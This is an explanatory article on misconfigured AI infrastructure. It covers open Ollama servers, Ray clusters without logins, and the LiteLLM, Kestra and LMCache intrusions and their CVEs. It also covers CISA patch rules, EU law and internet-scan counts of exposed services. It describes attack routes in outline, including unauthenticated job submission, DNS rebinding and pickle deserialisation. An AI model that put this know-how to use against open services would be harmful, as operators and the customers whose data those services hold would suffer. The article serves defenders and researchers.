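# Misconfigured infrastructure in AI systems: how open servers, databases and compute clusters leak data and let outsiders take over jobs

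## What surrounds an AI model, and what counts as a misconfiguration?

Misconfigured AI infrastructure is computing equipment around an AI model that gives outsiders access its operator did not intend. The model is a large file of numbers, and other software has to load it, pass it questions and store its answers. Most of this infrastructure is familiar, such as web servers, databases, file stores and clusters of machines that share work. Some of it accepts requests from anyone on the internet or has far broader permissions than its task requires. Strangers can then read private documents or run models at the owner's expense, and in worse cases they can run their own programs on the machines.

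Misconfiguration predates AI and extends well beyond it. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), a ranking by the software security non-profit OWASP, moved security misconfiguration from fifth place to second. Testing and security companies supplied most of the data, which covered more than 2.8 million applications. Of the applications tested, 3.00% had at least one weakness of this kind. That figure covers all kinds of web applications, with no separate count for AI.

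AI systems also concentrate power in a few programs. In August 2026 Microsoft, which sells both security products and AI services, described intrusions into three AI systems and observed that such systems gather credentials, data access and the ability to run programs in one place. Following a single question through a chatbot shows how this happens.

### One question

Suppose a shop has a chatbot on its website, and a customer asks, "Can I return a laptop after three weeks?" The browser sends the question to the web front end, the program that serves the chat page. The front end holds the customer's login session and the conversation so far. It is allowed to send requests to the systems behind it, which the customer's browser should not be able to contact directly.

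The next component is the AI gateway, a proxy such as LiteLLM that passes requests from many applications to several model providers. Without a gateway, every application would need its own copy of every provider's key. The gateway stores those keys and issues substitutes, called virtual keys, that work only at the gateway. The stored keys let the gateway run up charges on the company's accounts with all of those providers. According to Microsoft, a LiteLLM gateway may also hold the master key that administers it, the connection details of its own database and the rules for routing requests.

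No general-purpose model was trained on this shop's current return policy, so the application has to look it up. It sends the question through the gateway to a small model, which turns it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The application then searches a vector database, a store of documents and their numerical representations, for passages with similar numbers. The database holds whatever the company loaded, which might be public help pages or might include contracts and customer emails. Some accounts can add and delete passages as well as retrieve them. Some products combine several of these steps. RAGFlow, a platform for this kind of retrieval, processes the documents and also stores each customer organisation's model settings, including provider keys.

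The application now combines the passage and the question into one prompt. The gateway forwards the prompt to an inference server, which is software that loads a model and answers prompts over a network. The shop may run its own server, using a program such as Ollama or vLLM, or pay a provider to run one. The server holds the model and, briefly, the prompt. Some inference servers, including Ollama, also download and delete models on request.

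The answer returns by the same route as the question, and the system saves a copy of the exchange in a log store so that engineers can trace faults and costs. Customers never see this store, but after a year it may hold every question they typed, including names and order numbers.

### One training run

Suppose the shop decides to train a model further on old support conversations so that its chatbot sounds more like its staff. An engineer opens a notebook, a web page that runs typed code on a remote machine and shows the results underneath. Jupyter is the best-known example. Anyone who can open the notebook can run code on that machine, and so can do nearly anything the machine can do. The notebook often holds credentials for the training data too.

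The conversations sit in a file store, usually rented cloud storage, next to earlier versions of the model. The engineer cleans up the conversations and submits a training program to the job interface, the part of a cluster or workflow system that accepts code and runs it on the machines. Ray, which spreads work over many computers, and Kestra, which runs scheduled chains of tasks, both have one. Microsoft notes that because workflows exist to execute tasks, anyone able to create one may be able to run code directly on the worker machines.

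The GPU machines, whose graphics processors do the arithmetic of training, receive the training program, its data and any credentials it needs to fetch and save files. An experiment tracker such as MLflow records the settings and scores of each attempt. When training ends, the job writes a model file to the file store. The chatbot's inference server loads the model from there, so anyone with permission to overwrite that file can change what the chatbot runs.

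### Addresses, ports and logins

These parts reach one another over a network. An address leads to a machine, and a port, which is just a number, leads to one program on it. Many AI tools answer on a conventional port. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, a design for decoy AI services that record whoever contacts them, list the following among others:

| Part | Example | Port |
|---|---|---|
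| Simple web front end | Gradio | 7860 |
| AI gateway | LiteLLM | 4000 |
| Vector database | Qdrant | 6333 |
| Inference server | Ollama | 11434 |
| Notebook | Jupyter | 8888 |
| Experiment tracker | MLflow | 5000 |

A machine usually has several network interfaces. One of them, with the address 127.0.0.1, carries only traffic that stays within the machine, so a program that listens only there receives requests only from programs on the same machine. A program that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts requests on every interface. Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1 by default, but Hammouchi and Lenzini point out that its documented setup for multiple users changes this to 0.0.0.0.

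Whether that switch puts the server on the public internet depends on its surroundings. Outsiders can reach a rented cloud machine that has a public address and nothing blocking traffic to it, but not a machine that has only a private office address. A service that answers requests from the public internet is an exposed service. If it also performs its functions for anyone, without a login, it is an open service. A bank's login page is exposed but not open, because visitors must log in before they can use an account.

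Firewalls and reverse proxies commonly stand between a program and outside visitors. A firewall blocks traffic according to rules, typically about addresses and ports. A reverse proxy is a server that takes requests from outside, can check a login, and passes accepted requests to a program on an internal port. It can therefore protect a tool that has no login of its own, but only if there is no other way to reach the tool from outside. If the tool also listens on 0.0.0.0 and the firewall allows traffic to its port, a visitor can bypass the proxy.

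A login involves two checks that are easy to confuse. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. A gateway that recognises an intern's key has authenticated the intern. If it then lets the intern delete other teams' keys, the fault is in its authorisation.

Programs also use secrets (passwords, keys and tokens) to identify themselves to each other. Operators often supply these as environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. This keeps secrets out of the source code, but commands that run with the program's rights can still read them. In the LiteLLM intrusion, Microsoft recorded the intruders reading provider keys and database details from the gateway's environment.

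Many of these tools run in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs and partly isolates it from the rest of the machine. To make the program reachable from outside, the operator maps a port on the machine to a port in the container. Docker, the most familiar container software, opens that port on every network interface by default. Hammouchi and Lenzini warn that standard port mapping also replaces every visitor's address with the container network's own, without an error message, so logs look complete but show the wrong source for every visit.

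A cloud role is a set of permissions that a cloud provider attaches to a machine or a job so that programs there can open a file store without a stored password. Anyone who can run code on that machine can generally use the role too.

### Four errors

People use "misconfiguration" for several different mistakes, and it is worth keeping four of them apart because they need different repairs.

A service can be reachable from the internet when it doesn't need to be. The shop's vector database serves one application on the same private network, yet someone has given it a public address. Even if it has a strong password, strangers can try to guess it or wait for a flaw in the database's software. *Internet Exposure Reduction Guidance*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), addresses this error first, saying that operators should find out which of their systems the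 internet can reach and then ask whether each one has to be reachable.

A missing login is a separate fault, and it can do harm even on a private network. If an engineer turns off a notebook's password for colleagues' convenience, people outside the building still can't reach it, but any visitor or infected laptop on the office network can run code there. A default password is hardly better, because anyone can look it up in the manual. The US National Security Agency and its civilian counterpart, CISA, jointly advised defenders to remove default credentials and disable unused services (NSA and CISA, 2023).

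Permissions can be too wide even where the login works well. The chatbot only reads from the vector database, but its account can also delete everything in it, and nobody notices until someone else gets hold of the account. In the Kestra intrusion, a more serious case, the workflow engine had access to Docker's control channel, which can be used to inspect the other containers on the machine. The intruders used it to look through those containers' environment variables. Microsoft advises running gateways under a dedicated account that can access only the parts of the database they need.

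Leaving a secret where outsiders can read it is another misconfiguration. For example, a developer might paste a provider key into the code of the chat page, where any visitor can find it with the browser's own tools. The provider's login then works as designed but lets a stranger in, because the copied key is valid. Storing provider keys in environment variables is less clearly a misconfiguration, since outsiders normally can't see them, but Microsoft still recommends a managed secret store instead. Closing a port doesn't stop someone from using a key they have already copied, so the operator has to cancel the key and issue another.

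### Where misconfiguration ends and vulnerability begins

Official usage is inconsistent on whether a misconfiguration counts as a vulnerability. The glossary entry *misconfiguration*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a note that NIST generally counts configuration errors as vulnerabilities, but that its programme for validating security-checking tools treats the two separately and reserves "vulnerability" for flaws in software. NIST's definitions of "vulnerability" also range from any exploitable weakness in procedures or controls down to a mistake in a program.

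The narrow meaning of "misconfiguration" is more useful for AI infrastructure because it makes clear who has to fix the problem. A vulnerability is a defect in the software that the supplier has to correct. A misconfiguration is a setting or deployment choice that gives unintended access, even if the software otherwise works as designed. The operator can usually change it the same day.

Default settings are hard to classify as either vulnerabilities or misconfigurations. The CVE Program, an international effort to catalogue publicly known vulnerabilities, gives each one an identifier made up of a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2024-37032. The organisations that assign these identifiers are often the software's own suppliers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), they should treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, though they may exempt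 defaults that are consistently documented and widely known. They should not treat well-documented changes made by an authorised user as vulnerabilities. By these rules, an administrator who follows the manual and sets Ollama to 0.0.0.0 has created no vulnerability, however bad the result. Ray is harder to classify. According to its documentation, the cluster dashboard has no login by design and is meant to be protected by a firewall, yet the weakness behind a large attack campaign on Ray was assigned an identifier, CVE-2023-48022. The CVE Program expects more disputes over defaults than over other decisions.

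In practice, software flaws and misconfigurations often combine. CVE-2024-37032, a path-traversal flaw in Ollama, let a crafted file path lead the program outside its intended folder. An outsider could not have sent that path to a server that listened only on 127.0.0.1. Hammouchi and Lenzini attribute the flaw's remote danger to the recommended configuration, which makes the server listen on all interfaces.

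The LiteLLM intrusion probably also relied on two software flaws. The first, CVE-2026-42271, was in the gateway and let a logged-in user run commands on the machine. The second, CVE-2026-48710, was in the web framework Starlette and could weaken the login check, letting an outsider exploit the first flaw without valid credentials. Outsiders could use this combination only because the gateway was exposed. Microsoft has high confidence that the intruders entered through the exposed gateway, and calls the evidence consistent with the use of these two flaws.

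### Severity scores and the exploited list

Most CVE entries include a severity score from 0 to 10, called a CVSS score, which combines how easily someone can exploit a flaw with how much damage would result. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities* lists CVE-2026-42271 at 8.7. That score covers only this flaw, which requires the attacker to log in. It doesn't account for a second flaw that removes the login requirement, or for whether a particular company's gateway can be reached from the internet.

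A score also does not show whether anyone is using the flaw. The United States tracks this in a separate list, CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, which had 1,414 entries in its September 2025 copy. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for entry: a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. Scanning and published demonstration code do not count as exploitation, but a failed attempt does, even against a honeypot, a decoy set up to record attackers. An entry is therefore good evidence that someone has tried to use a flaw, but weaker evidence of how many victims there are.

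AI components now appear on the list regularly enough to matter. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported that CISA added flaws in LiteLLM, Kestra and Starlette on 2 September 2026. Federal agencies had until 5 September to address the Kestra flaw on qualifying systems and until 16 September for the other two. The security vendor FireCompass' *Weekly Report New Hacking Techniques and Critical CVEs* (2026) counted ten additions that week and gave the Kestra flaw the maximum score of 10.0. Six of the ten scored 9.0 or higher, so a team that used only that threshold to decide what to patch first would have left four exploited flaws for later.

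In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that changed the rules behind those deadlines. Agencies must rank patches by whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether an attacker can automate the exploit and how much control the exploit gives. If a flaw fully meets all four tests, they must fix it within three days and check for earlier intrusion. Agencies must adopt this timetable by 7 December 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and noted that the guidance does not address flaws that have no patch.

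It also largely leaves out the operator's own mistakes. An entry in the catalogue needs a CVE number, and a notebook whose owner switched off the password will not get one, so an organisation can install every listed patch on time and still run an open service. The directive comes closest to addressing this problem by requiring agencies to keep an inventory. They must identify and tag every publicly exposed system they manage, and confirm their exposed addresses and domain names to CISA each quarter.

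## Why do AI tools so often run without a login, and whose job is it to add one?

Many AI tools have no login because their makers expect people to install them on a private network that only trusted users and programs can reach. This trusted-network assumption leaves the operator to keep everyone else out, usually with a firewall or a reverse proxy. If the operator adds no protection, the tool accepts requests from anyone who can reach it. Hammouchi and Lenzini therefore see the large number of open AI services as a predictable result of this division of responsibility, and not only of carelessness.

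The assumption often holds at first. A student running a model on a laptop has nobody to keep out, and a password would only slow the work down. Problems begin when someone moves the same software to a shared server. It works just as well there without any protection, so the operator gets no reminder to add some.

### Ollama's local default

Ollama's local interface needs no login, and only its default address, 127.0.0.1, keeps other machines out. Ollama does require an API key for the hosted service it runs itself.

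An operator can open a local copy of Ollama to other machines by changing one setting, an environment variable called OLLAMA_HOST. Ollama's FAQ answer on how to expose the server on a network gives the default address and the variable's name, but doesn't mention a login or a firewall. The value 0.0.0.0 appears elsewhere on the page, in the example of how to set any environment variable on a Mac or Linux machine. A reader who only wanted to change some other setting could paste that line and open the server. Hammouchi and Lenzini call this the recommended way to deploy Ollama for several users. That is a little strong, since Ollama explains how to do it without advising it, but an operator who follows the instructions gets the same result.

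Some of the other setups on the page leave Ollama on 127.0.0.1 but still make it reachable from other machines. One puts Nginx, a web server often used as a reverse proxy, in front of Ollama and forwards every request. Others use ngrok or Cloudflare Tunnel, which can give a program on a private machine a public internet address. None of these examples adds a login. Each request reaches Ollama from a proxy or tunnel program on the same machine, so the local-only setting doesn't stop it.

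Containers weaken the local default too. A container has its own network interfaces, and a program that listens only on the container's 127.0.0.1 can't receive traffic from outside it. Programs in containers therefore usually listen on every interface, and operators rely on port mapping to control access. Ollama's example for running its container behind a company's outbound proxy maps port 11434 without naming a host address, so Docker uses its default and opens the port on all of the host's interfaces. The operator can limit the mapping to 127.0.0.1, but has to know that the option exists.

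Other projects then copy such settings into their own guides. In Drupal's *How to set up a provider*, which covers connecting that website software to AI models, the Ollama instructions include opening port 11434 in the machine's firewall to traffic from any address and starting Ollama on 0.0.0.0. The guide cites Ollama's own FAQ for the second step. This setup is probably harmless on a home network behind a router, but on a rented server with a public address, the two steps together create an open service. Neither step is needed when the website runs on the same machine as Ollama.

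Ray once had a default password too, which its developers added to Redis, a database that the cluster used for its internal records. The notes on that change, which accompany an early copy of Ray's *Security* page, mention moving the password into a source code file. Anyone can read that file because Ray's code is public.

### Ray and the network around it

A missing login matters more in Ray than in Ollama, because Ray is designed to run whatever code people send it. Its maintainers write on the current *Security* page that "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster", and that Ray will run malware the same way it runs a tuning experiment.

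They also divide the work between platform providers, who supply the machines, and developers. Providers must keep the network closed and give developers a safe way to reach the dashboard. Developers must run only code they trust and decide which applications to keep apart. The provider then has to give those applications separate clusters, because Ray doesn't isolate jobs within a cluster or limit what each developer can do there.

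This works in a company that has both teams. In a small company, one engineer may be responsible for both jobs without realising that the second exists. *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, by the security company Oligo, reports that industry experts Oligo spoke to did not know Ray's dashboard contained a job interface. It doesn't give the number of experts, so this is anecdotal evidence against a design that depends on operators knowing what to protect.

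### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In late 2023 the security firms Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale, the company that maintains it. Anyscale fixed four. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was the lack of a login, which let anyone who could reach the job interface run code on the cluster. Version 2.8.1 contained the fixes but still did not support authentication (Bishop Fox, 2023).

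In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale argued that the missing login was neither a vulnerability nor a bug, because Ray's purpose is to let people run arbitrary code on remote machines. Anyone who can send requests to the dashboard can already use it to run any program, so a flaw that lets them run one gives them no new power. On this view, the security boundary is the network around the cluster. Anyscale had considered adding a login but feared that users would trust it too much, creating a "facade of security". It also accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add a login in a future release as an extra layer of protection.

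This reasoning holds for people who are already inside the boundary, but it is much weaker for a cluster that somebody has put on the internet by mistake. A login would then be the only remaining obstacle, and without one, a single wrong network setting gives outsiders control of the whole cluster.

NVD's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, is labelled "Disputed" and includes Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network. The label means that the CVE Program has not decided who is right. The entry also classifies the weakness as server-side request forgery (SSRF), which means making a server send requests on an outsider's behalf, but that was a different one of the five flaws. The error may have come from the first version of Bishop Fox's advisory, which swapped the two CVE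 numbers. Bishop Fox corrected them on 4 December 2023.

Oligo's researchers objected that the "disputed" label could keep teams from finding the problem. Many scanning tools compare a company's software with lists of known vulnerabilities, and according to Oligo many of them skip disputed entries. Google's open-source vulnerability database, OSV, did not list CVE-2023-48022 when Oligo looked. A team could therefore scan its software, get a clean result and still be running an open cluster. Oligo called this a "shadow vulnerability" and named the attacks it found on such clusters ShadowRay.

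The gap in the database existed but has since closed. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) now gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 and flags it as disputed, and GitLab lists it in its own advisory database. The claim about scanners has less support, because Oligo names no products that it tested. Oligo also sells tools that monitor software while it runs, which it recommends as the alternative to scanning. Better scanning would have given only limited help, because Ray had no login to switch on for two years. An operator who was warned could only close the port or put a proxy with its own login in front.

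### Ray's optional login and CVE-2025-34351

Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, added a login that requires every machine and user of the cluster to present a token, which is a long secret. The login was off by default. The same day, VulnCheck, a security company that can assign CVE numbers, issued CVE-2025-34351 for that default. It credited the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh and gave the flaw a severity of 9.3.

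VulnCheck withdrew the entry after six days, on 2 December, at the request of MITRE, the non-profit that settles disputes over CVE numbers. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the assignment "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model". A later version of the notice adds that the assignment conflicted with CVE-2023-48022.

This decision fits poorly with the CVE Program's general rule that insecure defaults should count as vulnerabilities, though the exemption for documented and widely known defaults may cover Ray. The stated reason also favors makers, since it lets them settle whether a product is insecure by stating where it should be used. The decision also left the records inconsistent. The US database hides rejected entries from ordinary searches, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) still showed the withdrawn entry as a critical flaw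 with no solution in May 2026. Two teams with identical Ray clusters could get different warnings depending on which database their scanner used.

The login has since become the default in stages. It was still optional on 19 August 2026, as Emre Saglam of Anyscale noted in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (2026). According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 was the first to switch it on by default for clusters that run on one machine, and version 2.61 extends it to every cluster. The login's behavior also depends on whether a script starts a small cluster by itself or an operator starts the head node, the machine that coordinates the others, by hand.

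| Ray version | Script starts a local cluster | Operator starts a head node |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | No token login available | No token login available |
| 2.52 to 2.58 | Login off unless the operator enables it | Login off unless the operator enables it |
| 2.59 and 2.60 | Login on; Ray creates a token | Login on if a token exists; otherwise the cluster starts open, with a warning |
| From 2.61 | Login on; Ray creates a token | Ray refuses to start without a token |

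The open start in versions 2.59 and 2.60 is an important exception because operators often build larger clusters by starting a head node by hand. An operator who ignores the warning gets the same open job interface as in 2023. Operators can also switch the login off in any version, and a cluster on an older release doesn't benefit until someone upgrades it.

The delay had partly technical reasons. Every machine needs the same token to join a cluster, so suddenly requiring one by default would have broken working clusters. Oligo reported in its account of ShadowRay that Anyscale had postponed the feature for this kind of reason. The documentation for Ray 2.61 describes a launcher that copies the token to each machine automatically, but operators who build clusters by hand still have to copy it themselves.

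Ray's token never expires. Ray stores it as plain text, and anyone who can observe traffic on an unencrypted connection can copy it. Everyone on the cluster shares one token, so it keeps strangers out but doesn't restrict what colleagues can do. Ray's maintainers still tell operators to keep the cluster on a private network.

### When "local only" fails

Ray can be attacked on a developer's laptop even if it listens only on 127.0.0.1, because the web browser is also a local program and runs code from every website the developer visits. CVE-2025-62593 allowed a malicious page to reach Ray through the browser.

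Browsers normally prevent a page on one site from reading and controlling another site. DNS rebinding gets around this by changing which machine a site's name points to, so that the browser treats the malicious site and the local Ray service as the same site. Ray also rejected any request whose "User-Agent" header, which names the program that sent it, looked like a browser's. This check failed in Firefox and Safari, which let a page's scripts change the header, as the web standard permits. Chrome doesn't, so its users were safe from this route. According to Saglam, visiting a malicious page or merely receiving a malicious advertisement could be enough to let an outsider run commands on the developer's machine. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) adds that attackers could use the flaw against other Ray systems on the same network.

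Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw in November 2025. Almost nine months later, on 17 August 2026, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal civilian agencies until 20 August to deal with it. The people at risk were mostly developers who had old copies of Ray on their own machines, and a company's patching team may not know about those copies. Saglam advises checking container images and long-lived notebook environments for old versions.

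The token login added in the same release would also have stopped the attack, because a malicious page can neither read nor guess the token. It would have covered a gap in the fix as well, described in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026). Ray up to version 2.53.0 blocked browser requests that submit or change things but not requests that delete them, so a page that could reach the dashboard could still delete jobs or shut down a running model service. Both flaws came from trying to identify unwanted requests by their form. A token check avoids this problem because it rejects any request without the token, whatever its form.

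### The same assumption inside a cluster

Larger AI systems split their work between several programs, which exchange messages over an internal network. Developers often assume that every message on that network comes from a trusted program. LMCache, which speeds up inference servers such as vLLM by storing results they would otherwise recompute, is an example of the risk this assumption creates.

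LMCache can run as a separate server that other programs contact over the network. On 7 October 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed that this server had no login and unpacked incoming messages with pickle, a Python format whose data can include code that runs during unpacking. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), the server unpacked part of each message before checking its type. A single message could therefore run the sender's commands, and in the project's official container images they would run as root, the account with full control inside the container. JFrog gave the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, a severity score of 9.8 for servers that other machines can reach. No fixed version was available at the time.

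Like Ollama, the LMCache server listens only on its own machine by default. But the project's example configuration for Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines, makes the server listen on every network interface so that other machines can share the cache. An operator who copies the file loses the protection of the default. A firewall reduces the danger, but an intruder who takes over any machine with access to the cache server can still run code on that server.

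In 2025 Oligo reported that several inference servers had the same unsafe combination as LMCache, pickle and a messaging library called ZeroMQ. It traced the problem to developers copying code from one project to another. Copied code still relies on its author's assumptions about the network, which the developer who reuses it may never learn.

### Should the maker or the operator add the login?

The makers have a reasonable case. Only operators know their own networks, so only they can decide who should reach a service. A compulsory login makes a tool harder to try out and can break systems that already work. Anyscale's worry about false confidence also deserves some weight, because a shared token does little against an insider or someone who can read the traffic. Putting a Ray cluster on the public internet would have been unwise even with a perfect login.

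Those reasons justify isolating a cluster, but not leaving its login off. A default matters most to people who never read the security page, and the makers' case holds only if everyone reads it. Isolation also fails in ways operators can't easily see, as the browser flaw showed. In 2023 Anyscale doubted the value of a built-in login and thought it might mislead people. By August 2026 Saglam was recommending one even on a developer's own laptop, and describing isolation and authentication as complementary. Ray's maintainers have largely settled the argument by changing the default.

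A third party can also add the login. Red Hat has built network isolation and authentication for Ray clusters into version 3.0 of OpenShift AI, the platform it sells for running AI workloads. Anyscale likewise manages logins for customers of its hosted Ray service. These arrangements suit organisations that pay someone else to run the platform, but they don't protect an engineer who downloads the free version and follows an example from the internet.

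### What the law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on software and connected devices, requires manufacturers to supply products with a "secure by default configuration", unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. Under the regulation as adopted, this duty applies from 11 December 2027, and manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. It isn't clear how the duty on defaults will apply to a tool such as Ollama, whose maker could argue that listening only on the local machine is already a secure default.

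The regulation doesn't cover open-source software that nobody supplies in the course of a business. Organisations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use, without being their manufacturers, count as "stewards". They must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but they don't face fines. Companies that give a tool away and sell a hosted version are harder to classify. The regulation's recitals suggest that free software can still be commercial if its maker uses it to earn money from other services.

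European data-protection law places duties mainly on operators. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data must protect it with measures that suit the risk, and must ensure that it is not open by default to an indefinite number of people. A shop that loads customer emails into an open vector database would struggle to show that it had done either. The database's maker normally has no such duties if it only supplied the software and never handled the emails.

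US federal patch deadlines also bind some operators. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a June 2026 directive, covers federal civilian agencies but exempts national security systems. The rules it replaces required agencies to report their progress but, as SecurityWeek noted, did not penalise those that missed a deadline. Companies that sell cloud services to the government face firmer consequences. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies those services, brought forward its own rules on finding and fixing vulnerabilities to match the directive. Those rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, and after 7 March 2027 FedRAMP will revoke the certification of services that don't follow them.

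FedRAMP's rules allow a provider to deal with a vulnerability without a patch by making it unreachable from the internet, which is often the right answer for an AI tool with no login. But a federal deadline still requires a CVE number. CVE-2025-34351 is no longer valid, so any deadline for Ray's missing login would have to rely on the older number, which Anyscale disputes.

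## How many AI services are exposed, and how reliable are the counts?

Nobody keeps a register of the AI tools that outsiders can reach, so estimates of how many are exposed come from internet scans. Counts of Ollama servers alone range from about 20,000 to more than 175,000, mainly because researchers counted different things over different periods. Only a few researchers checked whether the servers would carry out requests from outsiders.

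### How a scan finds a service

IPv4, the older form of internet address, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for a program to scan them all. The program tries to connect to each address on a chosen port. If the connection succeeds, it sends an ordinary request and saves the reply. Censys, Shodan and FOFA run such scans continuously and let customers search the saved replies.

Because a reply on a port doesn't prove which program sent it, researchers look for a fingerprint, a feature of the reply typical of one product. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched FOFA for 15 AI tools using port numbers, page titles, response headers and site icons. Ollama is easy to recognise because its reply includes a message that Ollama is running. Jan, a chat program, is harder because the search relied partly on finding its name in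 page titles, and "Jan" can also appear in the titles of unrelated pages. Hou and colleagues checked some results by hand but give no error rate.

A fingerprint that is too narrow undercounts exposed servers. A May 2026 measurement published on longform.social found that about 80% of the Ollama servers Shodan recognised were on the tool's usual port. Searching only that port, as Hou and colleagues did, misses the rest.

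Scanning by address also misses services that respond only to visitors who ask for them by name, including many behind tunnels. Intruder, a company that sells scanning services, therefore started from names. Marr explains in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* that its researchers used certificate transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates websites use for encrypted connections. They picked out names that began with "ai" or "llm" or suggested particular AI tools. This gave them just over 2 million hosts with about 1 million exposed services. But a search of certificate logs would be unlikely to find services without a valid domain name, and Hou and colleagues found more than 210,000 of those.

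### Exposed, open, exploitable, compromised

Showing that someone has broken into a service takes four steps, and showing that it is exposed is only the first. The second is to show that it is open. The third is to show that it is exploitable, meaning that an outsider can use it to get something its operator did not intend. The fourth is to show that it is compromised, meaning that somebody has already done so.

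Each step, from exposed to open to exploitable to compromised, needs stronger evidence. A saved reply from a service is enough to show that it is exposed. To show that it is open, a researcher has to request something that a login should protect, such as a list of its models. An old version number suggests that a service is exploitable, but proving it usually means attacking the machine, which researchers generally can't do lawfully without the owner's permission. Evidence of compromise comes from inside the system or from traces that intruders leave where outsiders can see them.

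Services don't always move through these levels in order. A gateway with a login can still be exploited through a software flaw, as the LiteLLM intrusion showed. Some services are left open on purpose, such as a public demonstration of a university's model.

### How many exposed services are open?

Hou and colleagues' headline figure of 320,102 services, from a search on 20 April 2025, measures exposure. They then tested random samples from 13 of the 15 tools by sending requests without logging in. The other two tools had no standard interface to test. The results for seven of them were:

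| Tool | Exposed services listed | Sampled services that answered without a login |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 309 of 384 (80%) |
| Open WebUI | 37,242 | 2 of 381 (0.5%) |
| Jan | 28,445 | 5 of 380 (1.3%) |
| Jupyter | 24,531 | 53 of 379 (14%) |
| ComfyUI | 15,219 | 42 of 375 (11%) |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 10 of 362 (2.8%) |
| Ray Serve | 365 | 1 of 188 (0.5%) |

Scaling all 13 samples up to the full lists gives about 133,000 services that would have answered at least one request. About 94% of those are Ollama servers. The study is therefore good evidence that exposed Ollama servers are usually open, but it doesn't show the same for AI tools in general.

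A reply also doesn't necessarily mean that a stranger could control the server. The Jupyter servers replied only to a request for general information such as the software's version. None of the requests for files or running sessions succeeded, so the 14% figure doesn't count notebooks where a stranger could run code. Among the Ollama servers, 75% listed their models and 57% replied to requests to generate text. Some also replied at the addresses used for deleting or copying models, but Hou and colleagues say they sent only harmless, read-only requests, so those replies don't prove that a stranger could have deleted anything.

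Intruder used a stricter test, sending the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model. Of these, 1,652 (31%) answered. A server that lists its models to strangers is already partly open, so the 31% is better read as the share that would run a model on request than as the share that was exposed. Some of the others may have required a login for prompts or failed to load the model. The sample also differs from Hou and colleagues', because people who set up a name and a certificate for a server may be more careful than those who don't.

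Marr compares the 31% with the 18% that Cisco published in September 2025 and concludes that the problem is growing. But Cisco found servers through Shodan, while Intruder used certificate logs, so the difference could come entirely from the samples.

Both studies found that few copies of Open WebUI, a chat page often put in front of Ollama, lacked a login. Intruder found 24 among more than 12,000, or about 0.2%, and the share in Hou and colleagues' sample was 0.5%. Open WebUI asks users to create an account by default, while Ollama has no login to switch on. The contrast fits the view that defaults matter more than how careful individual operators are, although the people who install the two tools may differ in other ways. Flowise and Langflow, two tools for building AI agents, were exposed more often than Open WebUI but less often than Ollama. Intruder found 92 open copies of Flowise among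 more than 2,650, and 25 of Langflow among more than 300.

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN, which sells private network connections, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which refuses requests that lack credentials. Many web applications instead show every visitor a page with a login form. A check for HTTP gates alone would miss those forms, so some of the other 98% may still require a login.

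Researchers can test whether an AI service is open without using anyone's model. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes a probe for servers that give AI models access to tools and data through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. The probe asks each server to list its tools and resources but never runs them. If the server returns a full list, strangers can see what it offers, though some of the tools might still not work for them.

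### Why counts of Ollama servers differ so much

Counts taken at a single point in time are fairly consistent. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports 21,100 hosts in a single-day snapshot from around September 2025. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a Shodan search that returned nearly 20,000. The May 2026 measurement on longform.social, which used both Censys and Shodan, found 25,000 to 30,000.

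The much larger totals come from counting every address seen over many months. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project between Censys and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, recorded 175,108 different Ollama hosts over 293 days. Elzer and colleagues also cite *Ollama in the Wild* by Xu, Li, Qiu and Sun (ACM Internet Measurement Conference, 2026), which counted 152,137 endpoints over 362 days. That study ran longer but found fewer, so the length of the period can't be the only reason the totals differ. How often researchers scan and what they accept as an Ollama server probably matter too.

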